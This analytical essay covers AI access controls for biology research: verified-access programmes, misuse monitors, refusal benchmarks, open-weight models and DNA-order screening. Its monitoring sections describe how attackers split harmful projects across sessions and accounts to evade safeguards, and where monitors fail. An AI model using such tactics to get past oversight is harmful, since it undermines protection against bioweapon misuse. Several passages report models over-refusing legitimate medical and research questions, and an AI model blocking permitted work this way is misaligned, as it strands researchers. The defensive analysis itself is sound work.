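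The proposal divides the work of verifying users into three tiers, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. In the first, a researcher applies through their own institution, which confirms their identity, role and proposed use and takes responsibility for the check. The host decides which institutions it trusts, with stricter criteria for more dangerous models, and turns away anyone on government exclusion lists. Independent researchers and small companies would need a sponsor.

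The second and third tiers are mainly the host's job, because the institution can't see what happens inside the tool. In the second, the host screens each output and may hold a suspicious one for review. In the third, it looks for patterns over time that don't fit the declared work. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who is designing influenza vaccines and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. The same sequences would prompt a closer investigation if the researcher had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes. Only a person can suspend an account, ideally after consulting the institution, which knows the researcher's wider work.

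An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool could lose access for all its staff, and hosts would share lists of those they had excluded. This gives institutions a reason to check people properly before vouching for them. Feldman and colleagues cite a precedent, the US programme for dangerous pathogens, in which the government sets the rules and screens individuals while each laboratory controls daily access. They believe hosts could adopt their scheme immediately, but they report no trial of it.

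They also limit the argument to specialised tools. They argue that someone with neither an institution nor a research project has little reason to use software that can design pathogens, whereas chatbots have legitimate uses for much of the population. Wybitul's categories suit general chatbots better, because users without credentials keep access to everything outside the sensitive categories.

### What a credential leaves open

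A credential doesn't show what its holder intends, so a virologist who receives a protocol may be an attacker. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), which is about AI agents that act on people's behalf, argues more generally that a system can only estimate intent, and that calling intent "verified" hides the uncertainty.

Proponents argue that verification would make misuse harder and riskier, not that it would reveal users' intentions. Wybitul argues that an attacker who now needs only clever wording would need real credentials, which are harder to get and leave a trail. Feldman and colleagues add that users who know their activity is traceable have more to lose, and that monitoring can catch some of those who lie about their work. The case seems persuasive as applied to outsiders and opportunists, since most of them couldn't obtain a biosafety certificate or an institution's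 endorsement.

It is less persuasive for specialists, because the monitoring works best when the declared project is far from pathogens, as in the mitochondria example. A malicious member of an influenza laboratory could produce worrying sequences that fit the declared project. Feldman and colleagues accept that no access control fully solves the insider problem, and that a state could set up a front institution.

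The categories are also open to dispute. Wybitul's example puts viral surface proteins in the high-risk group, so our vaccine designer would need a biosafety certification to ask the antibody question, and a designer who works only on a computer may have no reason to hold one. If the experts moved the question to a lower risk level, an attacker with a valid passport could ask it. Designing a content filter involves the same choice, and Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that are essential to harmless work.

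Verification makes an overly broad filter less disruptive. The filter alone would refuse the researcher, but under Wybitul's scheme they can complete a check and carry on. Providers could also introduce the system to some users first, measure how much work it disrupts and adjust the thresholds. This lets a provider restrict more material without cutting off everyone who needs it. But the scheme helps only people who can get the credential, and Wybitul suggests manual approval in the meantime for those who can't. It also does nothing about dangerous material that the experts left in an open category.

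Somebody also has to judge whether an institution is trustworthy or a reason is sufficient. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such decisions ultimately rest on "good-faith judgments". Feldman and colleagues leave review times, appeals and the exact criteria for trusting an institution to each host. How much difficulty researchers would face therefore depends largely on choices left open in the proposals.

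## How the verified-access programmes for life scientists work

OpenAI and Anthropic both now give vetted life scientists more access than they give the public. OpenAI lets vetted organisations use GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life sciences research. Anthropic gives vetted professionals the same model that everyone else uses, but with safeguards adapted to biological research.

### Applying for GPT-Rosalind

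Suppose our vaccine designer works for a company that has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's help page for applicants, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, access to GPT-Rosalind doesn't come with a subscription or with membership of a company's workspace, the shared account its staff use for ChatGPT. Someone with authority to represent the company has to apply on its behalf.

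The applicant signs in, verifies their organisation, and describes the research and the intended use of the model. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the research preview that came before general release, required applicants to pass a government ID check, supply basic information about the business, and certify that their answers were accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge.

OpenAI judged applications to the preview on three criteria. Each organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedical science, improving public health or strengthening biodefence. It needed a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. It also had to limit access to staff with "a defined, approved need", withdraw access promptly and protect accounts against takeover.

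Only some of this information is verified. An ID check establishes who is applying, and business information helps to establish that the company exists. The descriptions of the research and the internal controls are the applicant's own claims, which OpenAI's reviewers then assess, though OpenAI doesn't explain how on either page. Unless the reviewers look at grant papers or contact people who know the work, as Carter and Butchello suggest for the riskiest tools, they are mostly judging whether an application is plausible.

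If OpenAI approves the company, a verified owner or administrator of its account must still accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation. A researcher who is neither can apply but can't complete the process alone.

### Who inside the organisation gets the model

Our vaccine designer still can't use GPT-Rosalind. In an enterprise workspace, OpenAI tells the owner to leave the model switched off for ordinary members, create a separate role with it switched on, and assign that role to approved users. Once she has that role, she can select GPT-Rosalind when she starts a piece of work.

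This arrangement depends on careful administration. A person can hold several roles, and a permission that is off in one role can still be on in another. An old or overly broad role could therefore give someone access to the model unintentionally. OpenAI tells administrators to review every role a person holds, including those assigned through a group.

The organisation vouches for its own researchers, as Feldman and colleagues proposed, but OpenAI reviews the intended use for the whole organisation, not for each researcher. OpenAI's instructions don't mention applying again for each project. If the designer moved from influenza to a more dangerous virus, her employer would know, but OpenAI might learn of it only from her requests.

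OpenAI also restricts approved organisations to using GPT-Rosalind for internal work by authorised staff. They may not share credentials or offer outsiders access through a product, API, agent or service. For example, an approved company that sells laboratory software can use the model in its own research but can't build it into the software. Without this rule, one approved company could give access to thousands of people whom neither it nor OpenAI had checked.

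The rules cover the model but not the scientific resources around it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a free plug-in that connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 databases and biology tools. An unverified scientist can therefore search the same public databases with a general model, but not with the restricted model, which is better at reasoning about the results.

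It is hard to say how much better GPT-Rosalind is than a general model. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks such as finding literature and designing protocols, the first GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. OpenAI also tested it with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences that the model couldn't have memorised. The model had to predict how sequences would function and generate new ones, and the companies compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. Its best submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for generation, but counting only the best of ten submissions favours the model. All these results are also from April, and OpenAI now offers newer models under the same name.

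### Discovery and Research

OpenAI places each approved organisation in one of two tiers based on its application. The tiers have different models and different biological safeguards. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments, and uses Rosalind 5.5. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research. An organisation in Discovery needs a further review before it can move to Research.

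The most capable model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is open to only some of the organisations in the Research tier. In enterprise workspaces it is off by default for the first two weeks, while administrators decide which approved users should have it. Organisations need separate approval to use it through the API.

OpenAI describes the tiers by type of work and doesn't list the questions each one covers, so the descriptions don't settle where a particular question belongs. The antibody question could come up in a literature review, which is Discovery work, or in designing a new vaccine, which might count as frontier research. A vaccine designer may find out which tier she needs only when the model declines to help.

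OpenAI applies stricter monitoring in Discovery than in Research, although Research offers the more capable models. This makes sense if the additional review gives OpenAI good reason to trust the organisations in Research. Looser monitoring there may also prevent many false alarms, since legitimate work on dangerous pathogens looks alarming. But it makes mistakes in admission more serious. A malicious researcher at an organisation in Research would have access to OpenAI's strongest biology model and be monitored less closely than in Discovery. Preventing misuse would then depend heavily on the employer's own controls against insiders, which OpenAI asked about in the preview application.

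### Universities and the changes since April

GPT-Rosalind opened in April 2026 as a research preview for enterprise customers in the United States. At launch, OpenAI named customers including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a research organisation. On 11 September the company ended the preview and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices to apply from 5 October.

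University laboratories in the United States have their own route, the Rosalind Academic Plan. The head of the laboratory, or someone designated to lead it, applies and then controls who has access. The plan includes free seats but not API access. It has separate eligibility and verification requirements, which a university's ordinary ChatGPT subscription doesn't satisfy. If the university has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the laboratory requests access through that agreement instead.

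A university email address isn't enough to qualify for academic access, and OpenAI warns that an approval doesn't extend to every department or laboratory at the institution. This is sensible for biology, because a university has historians and thousands of students as well as virologists. The academic route is still limited to the United States, although the main programme is now global, so a laboratory elsewhere would need an enterprise or business agreement.

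### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos, which can do the research that Fable passes to an Opus model. Anthropic doesn't have a separate biology model.

If our vaccine designer's employer uses Claude instead, she can, once verified, put the antibody question to Mythos, whose safeguards Anthropic designed for professional research and development. All its other safeguards stay in place, presumably including the narrow classifiers for weapons information, so verification wouldn't get her an answer to every question.

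Anthropic's plan seems to have changed over the summer. In June, The Decoder reported that Anthropic intended to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, while keeping the cybersecurity ones. By September, the company was describing safeguards made for professional work. If both descriptions are accurate, Anthropic decided to replace the biology safeguards with looser ones for trusted users instead of removing them. That is more cautious, because a provider can still block the most dangerous requests from a scientist it was wrong to trust.

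Mythos is most useful to people who design molecules. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, a first step in making many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. On three targets, Anthropic reports that the proteins attached ten times as strongly as the best entries in a public design competition. For one of these targets, a Nipah virus protein, the comparison covers only entries aimed at the same part of the protein. An entry aimed at another part was about as good as Anthropic's best.

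Some of the benefit comes from the change in safeguards rather than from the model. On a later test of protein design, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, so a scientist using an unrestricted Opus 5.5 would lose little on this task. The restrictions seem to matter even less for computational science in general. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well models carry out scientific work on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The standard error was about four points when Anthropic ran this benchmark on version 5.1, so the gap could easily be chance.

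### The government's part in admission

The US government has been directly involved in deciding who can use Mythos. Anthropic first offered these models to cybersecurity defenders through Project Glasswing, then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It had to suspend access after releasing Mythos 5 in June. It later restored access for a set of US organisations, after the government gave its approval and lifted export controls, according to announcements listed on Anthropic's Mythos page. Customers that had passed Anthropic's checks could therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

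Anthropic developed the life-science programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the government. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, but said it was working with the government to admit more US and foreign organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for advanced capabilities through the programme, and the newest model open to vetted applicants was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't mention a restriction to US organisations on that model's page, but it may still exclude foreign applicants.

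| | GPT-Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind Research | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | An organisation or a US university laboratory | An organisation, with further review if it is already in Discovery | Teams doing legitimate life-science work |
| Who chooses the users | The organisation or the head of the laboratory | The organisation | Anthropic describes vetting both individuals and organisations |
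| What approval unlocks | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for some, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Mythos, with safeguards for professional research |
| Monitoring | Stricter than in Research | Less strict than in Discovery | Anthropic keeps records for 30 days by default |
| What stays closed | Use by outsiders or in customer-facing products | Use by outsiders or in customer-facing products | Whatever the remaining safeguards block |

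Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs teams to apply to the company's verified-access programme if the safeguards interfere with their work. The programme is therefore a remedy for a broad classifier, much as Wybitul proposed.

### A comparison with cybersecurity

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works on the same principle but covers more models. In early September it gave security professionals certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has since added Mythos and will accept applications for future models. The programme has several tiers, which depend partly on the customer's type of plan.

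Security professionals can also do more without verification. Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploit code go to Opus instead, as do requests for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Much defensive work is therefore allowed, because it involves finding weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

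Without verification, users can get help with elementary or medical questions in biology but not with research, which excludes most of a vaccine designer's professional work. One likely reason is that biological work is harder to separate into permitted and restricted steps. Finding a software flaw is a separate step from exploiting it, but growing a virus can be the same step whether the aim is a vaccine or an attack. Verification therefore matters more to biologists than to many security professionals, who can already do useful work without it.

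### Decisions and missing figures

An organisation that OpenAI turns down should follow the instructions in its decision notice, and OpenAI cautions that applying again doesn't guarantee approval. During the preview, the company told applicants that those it couldn't admit might be eligible later. Neither page describes an appeal to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't report approval rates in their public descriptions of these programmes, nor how much misuse they have found among verified users or how often they have wrongly admitted or refused applicants. A high approval rate could mean that the applicants were strong or that the review was lax, and the number of misuse cases among those admitted would help to tell which. A count of wrongful refusals would show how many researchers the programmes fail to help.

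The companies may have good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of why applications fail would help a dishonest applicant prepare a better one. Totals would reveal much less, and they would be especially useful because the companies deciding on access have interests in the field. Anthropic, for example, opened a biology research laboratory in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*) and may receive applications from organisations doing similar work.

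## The case for inferring purpose from conversation, conduct and setting

Most people who ask a model about biology will never enter a verified-access programme. A schoolteacher, a science journalist and a doctoral student whose university has no agreement with the provider could have ordinary reasons to ask the antibody question, but none is likely to hold a credential that covers it. Supporters of the third position think the provider can still learn a good deal about these users from the rest of the conversation, the account's earlier activity and the product in which the model runs. It would estimate a user's purpose and keep revising the estimate, without asking for proof at the start.

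### Three harmless requests

One account might send three requests over a month: the antibody question, a question about how companies that synthesise DNA decide which orders to examine more closely, and a question about which laboratory suppliers deliver to private addresses. A vaccine designer might ask the first, a policy student the second and an amateur biologist the third. A safeguard that blocked any one of these requests without considering the others would mostly block people like them.

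This combination of requests could come from someone without an institutional affiliation who is studying how immunity recognises a virus and wants to know how closely anyone checks DNA orders. It could equally come from a journalist writing about gaps in biosecurity. It is a reason to look more closely at the account, but it doesn't show what the user wants.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between direct harm, where a single message is enough to realise a harmful aim, and messages that are harmful only in context. A monitor needs no history to catch the first kind. One of the benchmark's tests makes the second kind harder to catch by putting an unrelated harmless request between each pair of relevant ones. The benchmark also gives no credit for flags outside a certain window, including those raised too early. In our example, flagging the antibody question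 alone would be too early, because the same rule would flag every vaccine designer who asked it.

### Reading the whole exchange

If all three requests come in one conversation, a classifier that reads the whole conversation can connect them. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic already do some of this. They read each new message together with the conversation so far, according to Isak and Dressman (2026) in *Magnet*.

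*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to judge a full conversation. A language model receives a written constitution and the conversation, and is told to treat both as data and ignore any attempt in them to change its role. It finds the relevant criteria, checks the conversation against each one, and compares its conclusion with positive and negative examples. It then gives separate yes-or-no scores for harmful intent and harmful content, with a confidence rating and a short reason. The conversation counts as harmful if either score is positive.

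Under that rule, what users reveal about their purpose can only count against them. Someone who mentions wanting to hurt people triggers the intent score even if the question is innocuous, while someone who describes a vaccine project gets no credit for it if the content is restricted. This removes the incentive to lie, but it doesn't help our vaccine designer. To help her, the classifier would have to let evidence of a good purpose outweigh borderline content, which would make the choice of what counts as evidence very important.

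A conversation can contain better evidence of a user's purpose than a self-description. Someone who says she is designing a vaccine might paste in her own assay results, correct the model's misreading of them and ask follow-up questions that make sense only for a vaccine. A mismatch between a request and its stated purpose can also be informative. In test prompts from *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025), someone determined to edit a human embryo and a self-described bioethicist writing about the risks of misuse both ask for the exact laboratory procedure. The bioethicist's request fits the stated purpose poorly, because a bioethicist can usually explain the risks without the exact steps.

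A user's other conversations may also help to infer their purpose. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a classifier sorted individual conversations by topic substantially better when it also received a summary of the user's other conversations. But recognising a topic is easier than judging a motive, and those users had no reason to mislead the classifier.

### Adding up an account's history

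Isak and Dressman tested how much a model's safeguards weaken when it has no record of earlier requests. They took two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a Molotov cocktail, and split each into steps that look innocuous. They gave the steps to nine models in three ways: all in one message, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a fresh session. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time in one message, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions, but splitting the work made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were spread across sessions, which suggests that the models had been using context to recognise the project.

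Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a similar reason for monitoring across requests. Some attacks consist of hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, sent in the hope that one will work, and larger campaigns may be visible only across many requests. Detecting either requires storing prompts and answers for a time, which reduces users' privacy.

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps an inventory of the harmful capabilities each account has obtained. Experts first list harmful capabilities and group them by the kind of attack they serve. After each session, the system checks the model's answers and the results of any tools it used, and marks each capability with a one if the user obtained it and a zero if not. It combines these marks with the account's inventory using a logical "or", so a one never turns back into a zero. It flags the account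 when the inventory contains a large enough fraction of the capabilities listed for any one kind of attack.

Suppose a category has six components, the threshold is half of them, and each answer in our example supplies a different one. The third answer would then trigger a flag. Repeating the antibody question would add nothing, and a hundred sessions about cooking wouldn't dilute the evidence. Isak and Dressman compared this method with a detector that compresses the user's history into a short memory. That detector became less accurate when harmless sessions diluted the signal or an attacker flooded the history with duplicates.

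The inventory can only recognise attacks that somebody has listed, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the full set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance. Magnet also assumes that the attacker stays on one account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses work spread over several accounts. Its system gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning and groups the request with similar ones from other users. Within each group, it adds up the highest scores. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the earlier requests were individually suspicious, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to allow the latest request.

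For example, if three accounts sent our three requests and the scores were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, no single score would justify a refusal, but the total of 1.1 would pass a threshold of 1. This works only if the system groups the requests together. Brown and colleagues found that the pieces of a cyberattack share subtle features even when the attacker disguises them as ordinary engineering. A question about antibodies and a question about deliveries may have much less in common, and the experiments covered only cyber tasks.

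In simulated traffic, the system caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for around 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. But its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The simulations used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a provider's real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks.

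Cybersecurity also offers a precedent. Brown and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. A flag can also lead to human review instead of an automatic block. Anthropic's retention policy allows approved staff to read stored conversations through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged them.

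### What the operator declares

An operator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, can use the system prompt to tell the model what the product is for and who uses it. The operator of a homework app might state that its users are children and that the model should not give laboratory protocols. A vaccine company might state that every user of its internal assistant is a staff scientist. Users then don't each have to explain themselves, and an established operator often knows its users better than the model's developer does.

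An operator with a contract and a reputation has something to lose by lying in a system prompt. But an attacker who opens an API account can write a system prompt too, and may be the product's only user. The system prompt's declaration is therefore still an unverified claim unless the provider has checked the operator.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how such declarations affect refusals in biology. The researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, which gives them an interest in the subject. They used 36 protein-design prompts in 12 sets of three. Within each set, the task stayed the same but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. They ran each prompt five times under several system prompts, one of which described the user as a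 credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work.

| Model | Refusals with no system prompt | With the user described as a credentialed researcher | With an instruction to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

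Describing the user as a researcher didn't make either Claude model more willing to help. Sonnet's refusals on the ordinary human proteins rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, but that result comes from only 12 prompts and could be chance. Mistral and Nova had no refusals to remove, so DeepSeek R1 was the only model that became more permissive. The instruction to refuse had a much larger effect on the three models from other companies, so operators seem able to make some models stricter far more easily than they can make Claude more permissive.

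Weidener and colleagues attribute Claude's stability to a filter that acts before the model does. Both Claude models refused every prompt in the two riskier groups under every system prompt, and most of the refusals were blocks by Anthropic's API. If they are right, the operator's description had little effect because the filter did not use it. The test shows that a declaration in the system prompt is of little use unless the provider designs its classifiers to use it. The test took place before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it didn't measure how the company's newer classifiers treat operators.

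### When users give their reasons

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how 18 model configurations respond when users explain why they want to break a rule. They generated 1,290 requests for help getting around rules set by governments, employers, landlords and others. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the user had no special reason to break it. In the rest, the rule was unjust, someone was applying it unfairly, whoever imposed it had no right to, or the user's situation justified an exception. Another model judged whether each answer gave the user practical help.

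They also marked cases as dual-use if a helpful answer required inherently dangerous knowledge. In those cases, models helped with 2.8% of the control requests and 12.0% of the requests where the user had good grounds for breaking the rule. In the other cases, the rates were 7.1% and 40.4%. The models had only the user's description, so the results suggest that an unverified account of the circumstances can change an answer, but has less effect when the knowledge is dangerous.

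This is indirect evidence about science requests. The researchers compared different stories rather than the same request with and without a reason, so the kind of help requested may also explain part of the gap. Much of the dual-use material concerned cybersecurity and physical security. Having a good reason to break a rule is also different from having a legitimate research purpose. A doctor who wants to keep a patient's immigration status out of a database is asking the model to make a moral judgement, while the vaccine designer needs it to accept a factual claim about her work.

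Models didn't always help when they recognised a good reason to. They discussed the grounds for breaking the rule in 57.5% of the cases that had such grounds, yet they refused about three-quarters of those requests. Grok 4 was the most helpful model but not the best at telling justified requests from controls. It helped with 58.0% of the justified requests and 33.5% of the controls. A safeguard that uses context should be judged by the gap between those two rates, since a model can help more legitimate users just by refusing fewer requests overall.

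### Provisional access

Even a good estimate of purpose will often be uncertain, especially for a new account. Irregular, writing about cybersecurity, suggests that in such cases providers grant provisional access and periodically review the pattern of use, so the first decision doesn't have to be permanent.

The doctoral student who signed up yesterday could then get an answer to the antibody question while the provider monitors the account more closely. A few weeks later, a reviewer might find a literature review and a draft thesis chapter and relax the monitoring. If the reviewer found our other two requests instead, the provider could ask for proof of affiliation or restrict the account. Irregular would also have providers monitor refused requests, so a user who tries ten wordings of a blocked question leaves a record even if all ten fail. It recommends starting with basic monitoring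 and adding more advanced controls once the provider has usage data.

A provider that withdraws provisional access can't take back answers it has already given, so this approach works best where harm requires a long series of answers. OpenAI's conclusion that making a weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction supports using provisional access, provided the reviews are frequent enough. Provisional access offers little protection against an expert who lacks a single step. Requiring verification for expert-level techniques, as Irregular also recommends, would partly address this weakness.

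### Invented purposes and unusual research

A stated purpose is easy to invent. Isak and Dressman therefore argue that a monitor should track intent and capability separately, because a user can reword a request more easily than hide what the model produced. In their phishing example, the user asked for help with moving a website, writing a password-reset email and cleaning up demonstration content. Every stated reason was innocent, but the results together formed a working phishing kit.

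Later requests can still be checked against a stated purpose, much as Feldman and colleagues would compare a researcher's outputs with the declared project. Keeping up a false story for weeks takes more effort than typing one sentence, though a determined deceiver might manage it or switch accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that opening and rotating accounts can create detectable anomalies. It also suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to obtain, but those checks would bring back some of the verification that this position tries to avoid.

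Unusual research is a harder problem because tracking capability doesn't solve it. A vaccine designer who works on a dangerous virus for a year may legitimately collect many of the same components as an attacker, and her inventory never shrinks. The more original her work is, the less it resembles the harmless examples a classifier has learned from.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), a study conducted before Anthropic's August revision, found that the model refused even standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and questions from medical board exams. The study couldn't establish whether the biology classifier caused these refusals. Supporters of using context could argue that a safeguard would identify an exam from the whole series of questions, but the study didn't test that.

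Good results in the monitoring experiments also provide little evidence of how often a monitor would flag a virologist doing legitimate work. Isak and Dressman drew harmless conversations from a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT use, and Brown and colleagues used coding and web-browsing tasks. These are reasonable stand-ins for the general public, but they contain few people, if any, whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

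Supporters can reply that being wrongly flagged matters less if a flag leads to a review. A reviewer who reads the designer's whole project may understand it in minutes, whereas a classifier that sees one request can only block it or let it through. Providers could also set different thresholds for different settings, as Isak and Dressman propose for organisations, so that staff at a vaccine institute could collect more components than users of a homework app before being flagged. But the provider would first have to confirm that the institute is real, and a virologist working alone would still face the stricter threshold.

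## The case for placing controls outside the AI model

Supporters of the fourth position would put the main controls where materials or sensitive data change hands, and rely less on filters in AI models. A virologist working alone may never convince an AI provider that her questions are legitimate. But if her project calls for a viral gene, she will probably order it from a company that makes DNA, and that company can ask who she is and why she wants it.

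In a RAND interview, Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank, gives the main reason for placing controls outside the model: getting information out of it is "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra doesn't conclude that developers should drop their safeguards. That would follow only if filters on hosted models also burdened researchers without doing much to stop attackers.

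The second premise has some support. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models identical biology prompts and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse even the control prompts that the researchers had designed to warrant refusal. An attacker can look for the most permissive model, but a researcher whose employer pays for only one must accept that model's refusals.

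The first premise is disputed. It relies partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can do difficult laboratory work, but making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses. The 2025 laboratory study in which models often misled novices is evidence against their argument, but it tested models that are now old.

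### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the strongest argument against relying on hosted filters. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models in 2026. She reports that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She thinks many capable actors could remove them. She gives no figures for either finding, so frontier models could still be several months ahead.

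When someone runs an open model on a private computer, the safeguards in the earlier sections may all be absent. The user can switch off any classifier, and the provider has no account to verify or history to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but it treats highly motivated malicious actors as a concern. These actors may also be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the closed models' providers cannot observe them.

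Filters on hosted AI models lose value when attackers can switch to open models. As an invented example, suppose the filters stop half of all would-be attackers and controls on materials stop 90% of the rest, so five in a hundred get through. If every attacker can switch to an open model that is just as good, the filters stop nobody and ten in a hundred get through, while researchers who use the hosted models still face every false positive. The filters keep some of their value if the open model is worse or attackers don't know how to modify it.

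A government could try to control the release of open models instead. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it. Developers' own testing gives these bodies little evidence for that decision. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

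Restricting releases would also hinder people with good reasons to use these models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The article also reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. A virologist whose harmless questions Fable refuses might turn to an open model for the same reason.

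### How companies screen DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, and many already check both the sequence and the customer's identity. Suppose our vaccine designer orders the gene for a viral surface protein. The company compares her sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds no match and nothing odd about the customer, it makes the DNA. If it finds a match, it looks more closely at who she is, where she works and why she needs the gene, and may ask for the biosafety officer's approval. She would probably get her order, but someone who couldn't name a laboratory and wanted the same gene delivered to a private address probably wouldn't.

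Wybitul proposes much the same for AI answers, but screening an order is in some ways easier than screening a conversation. The company knows what it is shipping, whereas an AI provider has to guess what a user will do with a paragraph of text. The customer also has to provide a means of payment and a delivery address. A reviewer can take a day to check a worrying order, while a chatbot's user expects a reply in seconds.

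But an attacker only has to find one careless DNA synthesis company. Harvard's Belfer Center calls synthesis screening a major gap in US controls, and warns that malicious actors can exploit weak providers unless all of them verify customers, keep their lists of sequences up to date and report suspicious orders. It also wants companies to detect split orders, in which a customer buys a sequence in pieces. This is similar to splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking ones, and both are hard to notice when the pieces go to different companies because no single company sees the whole request.

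The law leaves much of the screening to companies. In the United States, existing frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private provider, according to the Belfer Center. The British government's screening guidance, issued in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening a legal duty across the European Union if the Parliament and member states adopt it.

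CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that static lists of known sequences won't be enough once people can easily design novel organisms. The think tank says this capability is well beyond today's most advanced AI, though perhaps closer than it seems, and worries that efforts to add new sequences of concern could quickly fall behind. As AI gets better at biological design, a company can learn less from the sequence, so it has to rely more on what it knows about the customer.

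### Restricting a narrow band of pathogen data

Some researchers want a similar check earlier, when someone downloads data. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed a proposal in *Science* to control access to certain biological data much as governments control access to sensitive health records. The proposal would keep most biological data open and restrict only new pathogen data that could materially increase the risk of misuse, Newsmax reported.

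They are less worried about chatbots than about specialised models that learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Some developers of these models have excluded virology data from training. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who co-wrote the proposal, points out that this achieves little if the data stay public, because someone else can train the finished model further on them.

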